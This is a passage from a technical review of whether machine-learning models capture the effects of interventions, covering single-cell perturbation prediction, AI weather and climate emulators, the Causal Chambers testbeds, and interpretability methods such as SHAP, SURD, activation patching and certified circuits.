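prediction for A and B together = (expression with A) + (expression with B) − (expression in control cells)

The baseline predicts a gene's expression under a pair of perturbations by adding the change each causes alone to the control value, with all values as logarithms. If expression is 2 in control cells, 3 with perturbation A and 2.5 with B, the prediction for the pair is 3.5. The baseline uses no data on pairs, yet all seven deep models had substantially larger errors. The result was the same with other error measures and across five random divisions of the pairs.

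The additive baseline can never predict an *interaction*, a case where two perturbations together do something other than the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a perturbation pair and a measured gene, or about 4 per cent. None of the deep models found them better than the baseline that predicts no change. That baseline can find some because most interactions are "buffering", meaning that the joint effect is smaller than the sum. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted that two perturbations would reinforce each other, and those predictions were correct even less often. For most measured genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary with the perturbation.

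The second test concerned genes that nobody had perturbed in the training data. It used three datasets from CRISPR interference, covering two types of cell, K562 and RPE1. Here the simplest baseline predicts the average expression over all the training perturbations. A slightly richer linear model describes each measured gene by ten numbers and each perturbed gene by another ten, then learns a table of weights that connects them:

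expression after perturbation ≈ average expression + (numbers for the measured gene) × (weights) × (numbers for the perturbed gene)

The model's predictions come from patterns in the training data. If two genes respond similarly to other perturbations, the model predicts that perturbing either one will have similar effects.

None of the deep models consistently beat the average or the linear model. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave the linear model the gene descriptions that some of the deep models had learned, it predicted at least as well as scGPT and GEARS did with their own final layers. So the deep models had learned something, but descriptions learned from unperturbed cells were only slightly better than random ones. The linear model consistently beat all the other approaches when it used perturbation descriptions learned from perturbing genes in a different type of cell.

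This is a careful study, and its authors asked the developers of the deep models to check their code. But it covers only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and includes perturbations that may not have changed their target gene.

The original claims for deep models often rested on weaker comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, by Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2024), reports that GEARS outperformed its competitors on screens of 1,543 perturbations in RPE1 cells and 1,092 in K562 cells. The paper compared GEARS with CPA, with a prediction of no change, and with a method that passes effects along an estimated gene network, but not with the average over the training perturbations.

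### Do the metrics hide real knowledge?

Simple methods also matched or outperformed deep models in other comparisons. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep models. In *Systema*, a framework for evaluating such predictions, averages performed comparably to CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

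Averages do so well partly because many perturbations share an effect. When turning down a gene harms a cell, growth slows and stress genes become active, whichever gene was turned down. A model can therefore score well by predicting only this shared response.

The choice of metric can also change how good a model appears. Suppose a perturbation changes the expression of three genes by 2, −1 and 0, and a model predicts 6, −3 and 0. The predictions correlate perfectly with the true changes, but their Euclidean distance from those changes is about 4.5, which is worse than the 2.2 from predicting no change.

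Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They simulated a network of 128 genes and trained a combination of scGPT and a second network, STATE, on millions of cells. The combined model's predictions nearly always pointed to the right perturbation (a score of 0.96) and captured the direction of the main changes fairly well (a correlation of 0.70). Yet its typical error over all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 when the average response was used as the prediction. The model might therefore help a biologist choose which gene to target, but the average would be a better guide to how far expression will move.

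*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, mentions several newer benchmarks with metrics on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, Chen, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compared six foundation models on several tasks, including perturbation prediction. No model was best throughout, and the rankings changed with the metric.

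*Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (Shoeibi and Yousefi, 2026) tests whether the internal activity of Geneformer, scGPT or UCE helps to estimate how strongly a perturbation affected a cell. Shoeibi and Yousefi fixed their rules before looking at the test data, so that no one could choose a favourable metric afterwards. To pass, a model had to raise R² by at least 0.02 over a baseline that used the expression data directly, both on average and in at least four of five training runs. Geneformer came closest, with an R² of 0.794 against the baseline's 0.765 in K562 cells and 0.836 against 0.831 in RPE1 cells, but it did not meet the full criterion in either cell type. scGPT and UCE scored below the baseline. This task is easier than predicting a perturbation's effects in advance, because the models receive cells that have already been perturbed.

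In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead blame how the networks learn. They point out that most of a cell's expression stays the same when one gene changes, so a network trained to reproduce the whole cell gains little by representing the change. As evidence, they show that they could identify the perturbation less accurately from the internal activity of three foundation models than from a standard linear summary of the raw data. Their own network splits its representation of a cell into a part that perturbations don't affect and a part that they do. Training penalises any difference in the first part between perturbed and control cells, which pushes the effect of the perturbation into the second. They report the best results on a common benchmark, with particularly strong gains on unseen pairs of genes. This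 claim needs an independent test, because GEARS also looked better than its competitors in the paper that introduced it.

Linear methods have improved as well. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, predict what a perturbation will do in a new type of cell when researchers have already tried it in others. They build on a method called COMPASS, which splits each effect into two parts:

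effect of perturbing gene p in cell type c ≈ βp·uc + gp

Here uc is the response that most perturbations share in that cell type, βp is how strongly gene p triggers it, and gp is the part of the response specific to that gene. A few measurements in the new cell type are enough to estimate uc, while βp and gp can be reused from other cell types. Sharma and Zelezniak also allow the gene-specific part to differ between cell types, and one version of their method adapts from as few as ten measured perturbations. They report better predictions than existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge.

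By late 2026, there was little support for the broad claim that pretraining on unperturbed cells makes the effects of new perturbations predictable. Some deep models might still capture specific effects that distance-based scores underweight. The case would be stronger if a model beat both the average and linear baselines on a metric chosen in advance for a particular use.

### Rare weather is not the same as a changed climate

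Changing a *forcing*, an outside influence such as extra heat entering the ocean, tests whether a learned weather model responds correctly to an intervention. This test is easy to confuse with forecasting a rare state, such as an exceptionally strong cyclone, which usually doesn't involve an intervention because the ordinary mechanisms occasionally produce such states.

A model can pass one test and fail the other. In the beam example, the predictor that uses both the load and the gauge still works for exceptionally heavy loads but fails when somebody sets the gauge.

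Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, tested forecasts of rare states by altering the training data. They trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet with and without cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, then tested each on storms of Category 5, the strongest. The versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without strong storms could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast Category 5 accurately. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

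FourCastNet gives a single forecast, but newer models produce many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the prediction is. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones of hurricane strength. It compared them with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using about 50 forecasts per storm from each. A model scored better on the main measure when it assigned high probability to positions near the storm's actual one.

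| Model and period | Storms scored | Better than the physics ensemble on location |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3, 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast, 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast (operational version), 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN, 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

The score excludes storms that too few of the forecasts reproduced. In 2025, the learned models' advantage over the physics ensemble was larger around cyclones than over the whole globe, which is evidence against the idea that they do well only in ordinary weather.

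However, FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the maximum wind in 2025, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference on average. The two learned models did preserve the tendency of stronger storms to have lower central pressure. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

The weak winds might come from the training data. All three models learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that itself underestimates cyclone winds. FGN and the operational version of GenCast were then trained further on analyses with stronger winds, yet their storms still resembled those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove the cause.

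These results do not contradict Sun and colleagues, because the newer models' training data still included strong cyclones. They also don't settle the matter for all extremes, since Zhang and colleagues (2026), as Chalumeau and colleagues note, found that physics-based forecasts were better for record-breaking weather.

A model can also forecast individual events well and still give the wrong frequency for them. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model, and used it to estimate how often week-long heat waves occur over France and the American Midwest. The network's estimates were wrong even for events that occur about once a decade.

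But the network's short forecasts were good enough to direct the physics model. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 PlaSim simulations in parallel and paused them at intervals to forecast each one's course with the network. They duplicated the simulations most likely to produce a heat wave, ended some of the others, and corrected for this selection when calculating probabilities. The estimates were accurate for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were reliable only up to about once in 50 years. They used the forecasts only to select which simulations to continue, so forecast errors could slow the search but did not bias the result.

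### Pushing a climate model

An *emulator* is a network that imitates a climate system or simulation with much less computation. It can reproduce the climate's usual averages and variations but still predict the wrong response to a disturbance, so forced responses need a different test. Similarly, a transformer predicted planetary orbits without applying the law of gravity.

Nobody can try every possible forcing, so Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, proposes testing the response to a small, brief push. The researcher runs many copies of the system, then repeats the runs after adding a small amount to variable j at the start. The *impulse response* Rkj(t) is the resulting change in the average of variable k after time t, divided by the size of the push. If the forcing is small enough for its effects to add up, the impulse responses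 determine the response to any forcing f:

change in the average of xk at time t = Σj ∫ Rkj(τ) fj(t − τ) dτ

where τ runs from 0 to t.

For example, suppose half of any change in sea temperature remains a month later. Adding 0.1 degrees every month then raises the temperature by 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which approaches 0.2 degrees. An emulator in which three-quarters of the change remains would predict 0.4 degrees, twice the true warming.

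Falasca recommends checking the variance as well as the average. An emulator that adds the same amount of random variation in every state could predict the average warming correctly and still produce too few heat waves if warming also makes temperatures more variable.

To find out why emulators fail, Falasca trained networks on a very long simulation of a small system that mimics the structure of a climate model. When a network received every variable, it reproduced the system's responses to perturbations, even though its training data contained no perturbations. When some variables were missing, whether it succeeded depended on which variables remained and on how the network represented the effects of the missing ones.

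A complete record can be enough to predict the effects of a small push because it shows what follows from each state of the system. The push moves the system to another state much like those in the record, so a network that accurately predicts what follows from each state will also predict what follows the push. If the record omits a variable, two moments can look identical in it and still develop differently. Records of the real climate always have this problem, because none includes every eddy and cloud.

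Falasca describes how ACE2, an emulator trained on ERA5, failed such a test. When Van Loon and colleagues warmed the emulator's sea surface one region at a time, it got the size of the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance wrong. Wu and colleagues (2025) later addressed this problem, but Falasca expects similar ones to recur in general-purpose emulators. He instead built a deliberately coarse model that includes only large-scale patterns of sea temperature and a single global figure for radiation. It reproduced most of the usual statistics. Its predicted responses are harder to check because nobody can warm a patch of the real Pacific and measure the effect.

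### The Causal Chambers

In a laboratory, researchers can repeat an intervention thousands of times. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices built to test methods with such interventions. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers. The other is a light tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, light sensors and a camera. A computer can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41 numerical and categorical variables, and can collect millions of measurements a day.

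Each device comes with a causal graph, which Gamella and colleagues drew from the known physics and checked with randomised experiments. A missing arrow is less certain than one that is drawn, because an effect may be too weak to detect. Some outside influences also remain, such as changes in the weather, which affect all the barometers at once.

One of their trials closely resembles the beam example. They used linear regression to predict the reading of the first light sensor from other variables in the tunnel, then intervened on the light source, the filters and the settings of other sensors. A predictor that used only the direct causes (the red, green and blue settings of the light source) had the most stable error. Predictors with additional inputs were more accurate under the training conditions but less accurate when an intervention affected those inputs.

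The theory predicts this result, which contrasts with Nastl and Hardt's finding that causal predictors had no advantage in tables of social and medical data. The chambers come much closer to the theory's conditions because the interventions are strong, the direct causes are known, and the experimenter can leave the target's mechanism unchanged.

The neural networks in two other trials also became less accurate when conditions changed. One estimated the position of the hatch from the rise and fall in air pressure after a burst from a fan. It could fail when the researchers had the barometer combine more raw readings into each measurement, which normally makes measurements more precise. The hatch and the air behaved as before, but the network had apparently relied on fine details of the signal.

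Experiments with the chambers also show that simulated data can make a method look more reliable than it is. Gamella and colleagues used symbolic regression to look for Malus's law, which states that the light passing through two polarising filters is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them. On simulated data with Gaussian noise, the method found the law in all five runs. On real measurements, it returned a different formula each time, though the formulas all fitted about equally well.

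Even a device built to have a known causal structure can be subject to unexpected influences, such as the background light that Kühne and colleagues suspected in their later trial with the light tunnel. Gamella and colleagues treat the chambers as a sanity check. A method that fails on them may well fail on harder problems, but success does not show that it will work on a cell or the climate.

### Does the training data have to contain perturbations?

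In all three fields, models' accuracy under ordinary conditions poorly predicted their accuracy after a change. The fields differ in what a model could have learned about such changes from its training data.

Sequencing destroys a cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. Data from unperturbed cells are therefore snapshots which, like the records of load, bending and gauge reading, show which quantities vary together but usually not which would change if somebody altered another. This may be why pretraining on millions of such cells helped so little. Perturbation data do help, but it matters which perturbations they cover. The additive baseline used measurements from perturbing each gene in the pair separately, and the best linear model was trained on perturbations in another type of cell. Predicting the effect of perturbing a gene is much harder when nobody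 has perturbed it before, because knowing what one gene does may reveal little about another.

Weather records contain no controlled perturbations either, but they show how each state of the atmosphere evolves. Falasca's results on a small system suggest that this can be enough to predict the response to a perturbation if the record is complete and the perturbation is small. Neither condition holds for a large change in the real climate. Training on simulations with altered forcing would partly make up for this, but the emulator would also learn the simulation's errors.

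In the chambers, researchers can choose which perturbations to include in the training data and which to hold out for testing. They could train one model on data in which only the light source changes and another on data that also includes changes to the sensors, then measure how much the extra interventions help. Sun and colleagues did something similar by removing cyclones from the training data, but they could only remove storms that had already happened.

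## Do explanations of a model show what would happen under intervention?

Scientists who cannot experiment on a system sometimes examine a model of it. They calculate how much each input contributed to a prediction, or they alter the model's internal activity and see how the output changes. This costs far less than a laboratory experiment, but the results may be true only of the model.

### The world, the input and the activations

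An engineer who uses a learned model to predict how a beam bends can intervene in three places. She can change the world, by loading the beam or forcing the gauge's reading. She can change the model's input, by typing in a different number without changing the beam. If the model is a neural network, she can also change its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. Only an intervention on the world shows directly what causes what in it.

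The table shows the average effect of four changes when the predictor is (X1 + X2)/2, where X1 is the load and X2 is the gauge reading.

| Change | Effect on the bending | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the load on the beam by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force the gauge up by 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Type in a load that is higher by 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Type in a gauge reading that is higher by 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

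An increase in the real load also raises the gauge reading, so both inputs rise and the prediction is right. If the engineer raises only the load input, the prediction rises by half as much. Changing one input is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of a real intervention, even when that input is a cause.

### How attribution scores work

An *attribution score* is a number for how much an input contributed to a model's output. The best-known method is SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts Lloyd Shapley's rule from 1953 for sharing the gains of a game among its players. The players are the inputs, and the gain is the difference between this prediction and the average one. The calculation goes as follows:

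1. Choose a *value function* v(S), which gives the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known.
2. Reveal the inputs one at a time, in some order, and record how much each one changes v.
3. Repeat for every possible order and average the changes.

With M inputs there are M! orders, so the score is

score of input i = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over the orders and S contains the inputs revealed before i. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains, this is the only way of sharing out the difference that satisfies certain conditions, once the value function is fixed. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the inputs, so software usually approximates it.

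*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as an input of all zeros:

score of input i = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α from 0 to 1

Here f is the model, and the integral is the average sensitivity of the output to input i along the straight line from the baseline to x. These scores also add up to the difference in output between x and the baseline, but they can differ from SHAP's. For f = X1²·X2 with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 5.3 to X1 and 2.7 to X2, while the Shapley rule with the same baseline gives 4 to each.

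Suppose the load and the gauge both read 2, so (X1 + X2)/2 predicts a bend of 2. For a linear model, the usual version of SHAP multiplies each weight by the input's distance from its average, which gives 1/2 × 2 = 1 for each input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result. These scores are correct about the predictor, because replacing either input with 0 would lower the prediction by 1. But forcing the real gauge to 0 would not change the bending, while removing the real load would reduce it by 2 on average.

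### Faithful to the model or to the data?

Calculating v(S) requires choosing values for the unknown inputs. A *conditional* value function draws them from their distribution given the known inputs, so a heavy load comes with a high gauge reading. A *marginal* one draws them from their overall distribution, whatever the known inputs are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute.

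Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal approximation is correct, rather than the definition it was meant to approximate. They distinguish an object's true features from the algorithm's inputs. The inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. Setting one input leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so the marginal version correctly gives the effect of intervening on that input.

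They support this with an example in which two inputs are always equal and the model uses only one of them. The load and the clerk's copy of it in a second column are such a pair. If the predictor uses only the original column and the load is 2, the marginal scores are 2 for the load and 0 for the copy. The conditional scores are 1 each, although changing the copy cannot affect the prediction.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a different problem with the marginal version, which runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a load of 2 with a copy of −1. Training did not constrain the model's output for these combinations, so the scores for a flexible network may depend partly on arbitrary behaviour.

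Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose, and they give an experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a model on records from a lending website to predict whether applicants would default. For each type of score, they ranked an applicant's inputs and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the marginal ranking, so an applicant who wants to know what to change to satisfy this model should use marginal scores. But the experiment measured only the model's output, so it does not show that the changes would make anyone more likely to repay.

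Their other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to genes that the model had not picked. But in the simulation, genes affected the response and never the reverse. If the response had altered the activity of some genes, conditional scores would probably have given those genes credit too.

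*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third value function, in which the intervention acts on the features in the real world. When someone sets the load, the gauge reading changes in response, and the model receives both numbers. This value function requires a causal graph. The table compares the scores when both inputs are 2. The last row applies the Shapley rule to the bending itself instead of the prediction.

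| What v(S) measures | Load | Gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with the other inputs at their usual distribution (marginal) | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction, given the observed inputs (conditional) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Prediction, after setting the features in the world (causal) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bending, after setting the features in the world | 2 | 0 |

Even the causal version gives credit to the gauge, because it explains the prediction and the predictor does use the gauge.

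Marginal and conditional scores cannot show what causes what in the world, because they would be the same in the reversed system, where the gauge moves the beam. But the values in the last row would change to 0 for the load and 1.33 for the gauge.

The terminology is also confusing because many papers call the marginal scores "interventional". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats a recommendation from *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that every paper state which Shapley value it computes. A reader also needs to know whether the intervention was on the model's input or on the world.

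### Maps of turbulent flow

One of the stronger cases for using attribution scores in science comes from fluid dynamics. Turbulent flow near a wall, such as the surface of a wing or the inside of a pipe, contains *coherent structures*, which are regions of organised motion such as long streaks of slow and fast fluid. Researchers have studied these structures for decades but disagree about which matter most.

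Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa (2023), in *Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning*, trained a network to predict how a flow would develop, then used SHAP to score how important each structure was to the prediction. The most important structures were not always those that contributed most to the Reynolds shear stress, a measure of how much momentum the turbulent motion carries. Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa (2024), in *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence*, avoided having to define the structures beforehand by scoring every grid point of a simulated channel flow and grouping the high-scoring points into regions. These regions agreed with the classical structures to differing degrees.

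Such a map can draw attention to something the usual definitions miss. *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence* (2026) reports that SHAP regions in the flow over a wing contained fast and slow fluid side by side. Boundaries between fast and slow fluid are a familiar feature of turbulence, and other researchers have associated shear layers near the wall with its production.

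Vinuesa and colleagues go further in their Perspective and write that gradient-based SHAP can "identify causal importance in the physical flow domain". Vinuesa is also an author of both mapping studies. This reading needs several assumptions:

- **Complete input.** The network must receive everything that affects both the recorded flow and its future. Time order alone is not enough, since a barometer's needle also falls before the storm.
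- **Correct responses to altered flows.** The scores depend on the network's output for flows that somebody has artificially changed. A real fluid cannot change speed at one grid point without moving the fluid around it, so some of these flows may be physically impossible.
- **The right outcome.** A region can matter greatly for predicting the next state of the flow and very little for drag.

The first assumption is more plausible for a simulated flow than for most data, because the simulation records the whole velocity field. Researchers can also check the map directly by disturbing a region of the flow and running the simulation forward, but they still have to decide what importance means. *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence* cites one such comparison, in which kinetic energy was a good guide to where disturbances grew most in absolute terms but a much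 poorer one in relative terms. Controllers guided by SHAP maps give another kind of evidence, because they act on the flow.

### Splitting information into parts

SHAP starts from a trained model, whereas SURD starts from recorded variables. Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán introduced it in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024). It measures how much observing the present values of some variables reduces uncertainty about the future value of a target, and divides the total:

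uncertainty about the target = redundant + unique + synergistic + leak

*Unique* information comes from one variable alone, *redundant* information is available from each of several variables, and *synergistic* information is available only from variables observed together. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time at random. Neither switch alone gives any information about the lamp, but together they determine it, so all the information is synergistic. The *leak* is the uncertainty that remains after observing every recorded variable.

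This is useful because a method that examines one variable at a time would miss both switches. A sequel, *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025), also calculates the parts for particular values of the target, so researchers can see, for example, whether different variables matter in extreme conditions.

"Observational causality" is a fair description because nobody intervenes. SURD counts only information about the future, so it excludes a gauge that responds after the beam has bent, but not the barometer. If the records contain the needle but not the air pressure, SURD attributes the pressure's influence on the storm to the needle. If they contain both and the two match exactly, SURD reports the information as redundant, but we cannot tell from the numbers which of the two affects the weather.

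A causal reading requires that the records include every common cause and that the causes do not always vary together. A small leak does not guarantee either condition. If the barometer needle predicted storms perfectly, the leak would be zero even if the records omitted air pressure, the common cause of both.

Calculating SURD for every point of a flow takes too much computation, so Vinuesa and colleagues suggest applying it to a few variables learned by a network and using SHAP to find the corresponding regions of the flow. This approach relies on the assumptions of both methods. It also has the problem that Jørgensen and colleagues raised, because an engineer may be unable to change one learned variable without changing the others.

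### Activation patching

Attribution scores treat the model as a box with inputs and an output. *Activation patching* opens the box by copying activations from one run of a network into another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate it with a language model that has to continue the text "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to". The expected next word is "John". To test whether a particular component of the network contributes, a researcher does the following:

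1. Run the model on this text and record its activations.
2. Run it on a second text with the names swapped, and record those activations too.
3. Run the first text again, but replace the chosen component's activation with its value from the second text.
4. Check how far the output moves from "John" towards "Mary".

*Ablation* is a simpler version in which the researcher sets the activation to zero or to its average.

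The beam predictor can be treated as a very small network in which one internal unit computes A = X1/2, another computes B = X2/2, and the output is A + B. When the load and the gauge reading are both 2, each unit equals 1 and the prediction is 2. When the gauge reading is −2 instead, B is −1 and the prediction is 0. Copying B from the second run into the first changes the prediction from 2 to 0, so B accounts for the whole difference between the runs. This is a real intervention on the network, but it does not change how the beam bends.

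The patching method can also affect the result. Patching gives the rest of the network a combination of activations that may never occur in normal use, much as marginal SHAP scores use impossible inputs.

### Causal abstraction

Patching one component shows whether it matters, but not what it computes. *Causal abstraction* tests a hypothesis about the computation itself. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks that it first computes the subtotal T = a + b. She can test this as follows:

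1. Write the hypothesis as a small causal model, in which T = a + b and the output is T + c.
2. Choose the activations that she thinks hold T. This is the *alignment* between the causal model and the network.
3. Take two inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, keep the first input but set T to its value from the second, which is 9. The model then gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same in the network by copying the chosen activations from the second run into the first. This is called an *interchange intervention*.
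5. Compare the results, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. An output of 6 would mean that the chosen activations had no effect, and 15 would suggest that they held the full sum. A network may spread one quantity over many activations. *Distributed alignment search*, a method from Geiger and colleagues, therefore searches for a suitable combination of activations instead of testing one unit at a time.

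A high rate of agreement between predicted and actual outputs is much stronger evidence for a causal hypothesis than a single successful patch, because the hypothesis predicts a specific output for every pair of inputs. But this evidence covers only the inputs and interventions tested, and another causal model might fit them equally well.

### What each method supports

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's three levels to compare what interpretability methods show with what researchers often conclude from them. A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to reconstruct the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

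| Method | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Someone can read the concept from these activations | The network uses the concept |
| Ablation or patching | Changing this component changes the output on the inputs tested | This component is the mechanism, or the only one |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few features at a time are enough to rebuild the activations | These are the network's own concepts |

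A probe can mislead by recovering a variable that the model does not use. If a predictor uses only the original load column, a probe can still read the clerk's copy perfectly from its activations, because they contain the load. The frozen readout of gravitational force that Internò and colleagues reported is also a probe, so it could mislead in the same way.

Ablation can miss a component's role as well as exaggerate it. If two components do the same job and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it plays no part.

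Sparse autoencoders minimise reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, and many sets of features can do this almost equally well. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are the right ones. Joshi and colleagues suggest training on pairs of inputs between which the concepts vary. This can identify the concepts if the variation is rich enough, but if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, for example, no amount of data will separate them. Invariant causal prediction has a similar limit when its settings change too little.

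SHAP and integrated gradients also belong to the level of association in this scheme, because nobody intervenes on the process that generated the data. Janzing and colleagues would describe the same calculation as an intervention on the algorithm's inputs. The two descriptions are compatible because the first refers to the process that generated the data and the second to the algorithm. Some scores are unreliable even as descriptions of the model. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which saliency maps, which highlight the inputs with the largest gradients, changed little after researchers randomised the network's parameters.

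They seem too strict about counterfactuals in one respect. They argue that patching cannot in general establish what a model would have produced for one particular prompt, because this requires inferring the hidden factors behind the original run. But a network with fixed weights and no random sampling has no hidden factors, so rerunning the prompt with the altered activation gives the answer. The objection is more convincing for questions about a human concept such as honesty, because nobody knows which change to the activations would alter honesty and nothing else.

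Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers overstate their evidence. About 53 per cent were worded more strongly than the method could support, for instance when researchers used a probe but wrote that the model "encodes" a concept. This pilot study assessed wording and does not show that the findings are wrong. Language models did most of the classification, and seven of them agreed only moderately (0.56 for the strength of the wording, where 1 is perfect agreement). Many researchers also use "encodes" loosely, and the share fell to 47 per cent when the team no longer counted cases that rested on such conventions.

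### Certified circuits

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is meant to be responsible for one behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers usually find it from a set of examples, and the result can change when they swap a few of them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give a procedure that limits this instability:

1. Delete each example at random with a fixed probability, 0.6 in their main image experiments.
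2. Run any circuit-finding method on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and count how often the method selects each component.
4. Include a component if it appears in more than a threshold share of circuits, here 95 per cent. Exclude it if it is absent from more than 95 per cent. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out of the circuit.

Their theorem states that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, every decision to include or exclude a component stays the same after up to r insertions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

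r = log(1.5 − threshold) / log(deletion probability), rounded down

With these values, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Larger sets of examples allow higher deletion probabilities, and the researchers report guarantees for up to 59 changes.

The formula appears to support a slightly weaker guarantee than the theorem states. Suppose the method selects a component whenever at least one of six particular photographs survives the deletion. This happens with probability 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95.3 per cent, so the procedure includes the component. Without one of the six photographs, the probability falls to 92.2 per cent, and the procedure makes no decision. The formula does ensure that an included component would still appear in more than half of the circuits.

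The certified circuits were also smaller and scored better than ordinary ones. For one image network, they correctly classified 95 per cent of images from a standard collection using 34 per cent of the network's components, while ordinary circuits classified 83 per cent using 70 per cent of the components. On a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94 per cent and the full network scored 7 per cent. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score. These figures therefore do not show that the circuits recognise objects better than the full network.

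In the circuit for digital watches, the included components responded to dials and watch faces, while many of the excluded ones responded to hands and wrists. Random deletion can expose a shortcut like hands and wrists if it depends on a few photographs, but not if it is present throughout the data. In the beam example, deleting rows from the original setting would never remove unit B from the circuit, because the gauge is informative in every subset of reasonable size. The circuit would be stable under these deletions but would still fail if someone unplugged the gauge.

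The guarantee covers changes to the examples used to find the circuit. It does not cover changes to the network's input, which certificates for classifiers address, or interventions on the world. It also does not show that the circuit is the only one that could produce the behaviour.

### Connecting a mechanism in the model to one in the world

Even a perfect account of a network's computation would not show whether the world works the same way. Joshi and colleagues point out that a network's design or training may lead it to learn a different process from the one that generated the data.

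Causal abstraction suggests how to connect them, because its small causal model can describe the world as well as the network. A researcher would then have to intervene on both and compare the results. Suppose she thinks that some activations of an orbit-predicting network hold the planet's acceleration. She could test this in two steps:

1. Move the simulated planet closer to its star, give the network the new positions, and check whether the activations change as the acceleration does.
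2. Return the planet to its old position and copy in the activations from the closer orbit. The predicted next position should move by Δt² times the change in acceleration. In the simulator, an extra force that produces the same acceleration should move the planet by about the same distance.

The first step alone is just a probe under new conditions, and copying activations without the comparison in the simulator would show only how the network uses those activations. The result also depends on the range of interventions tested. The network with a two-position memory might pass both steps but fail if someone doubled the mass of the star.

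In the beam example, an engineer who experimented only on the load would find no fault in the predictor. Patching would show her that the prediction depends on the gauge, so she should also test what happens when she forces the gauge.

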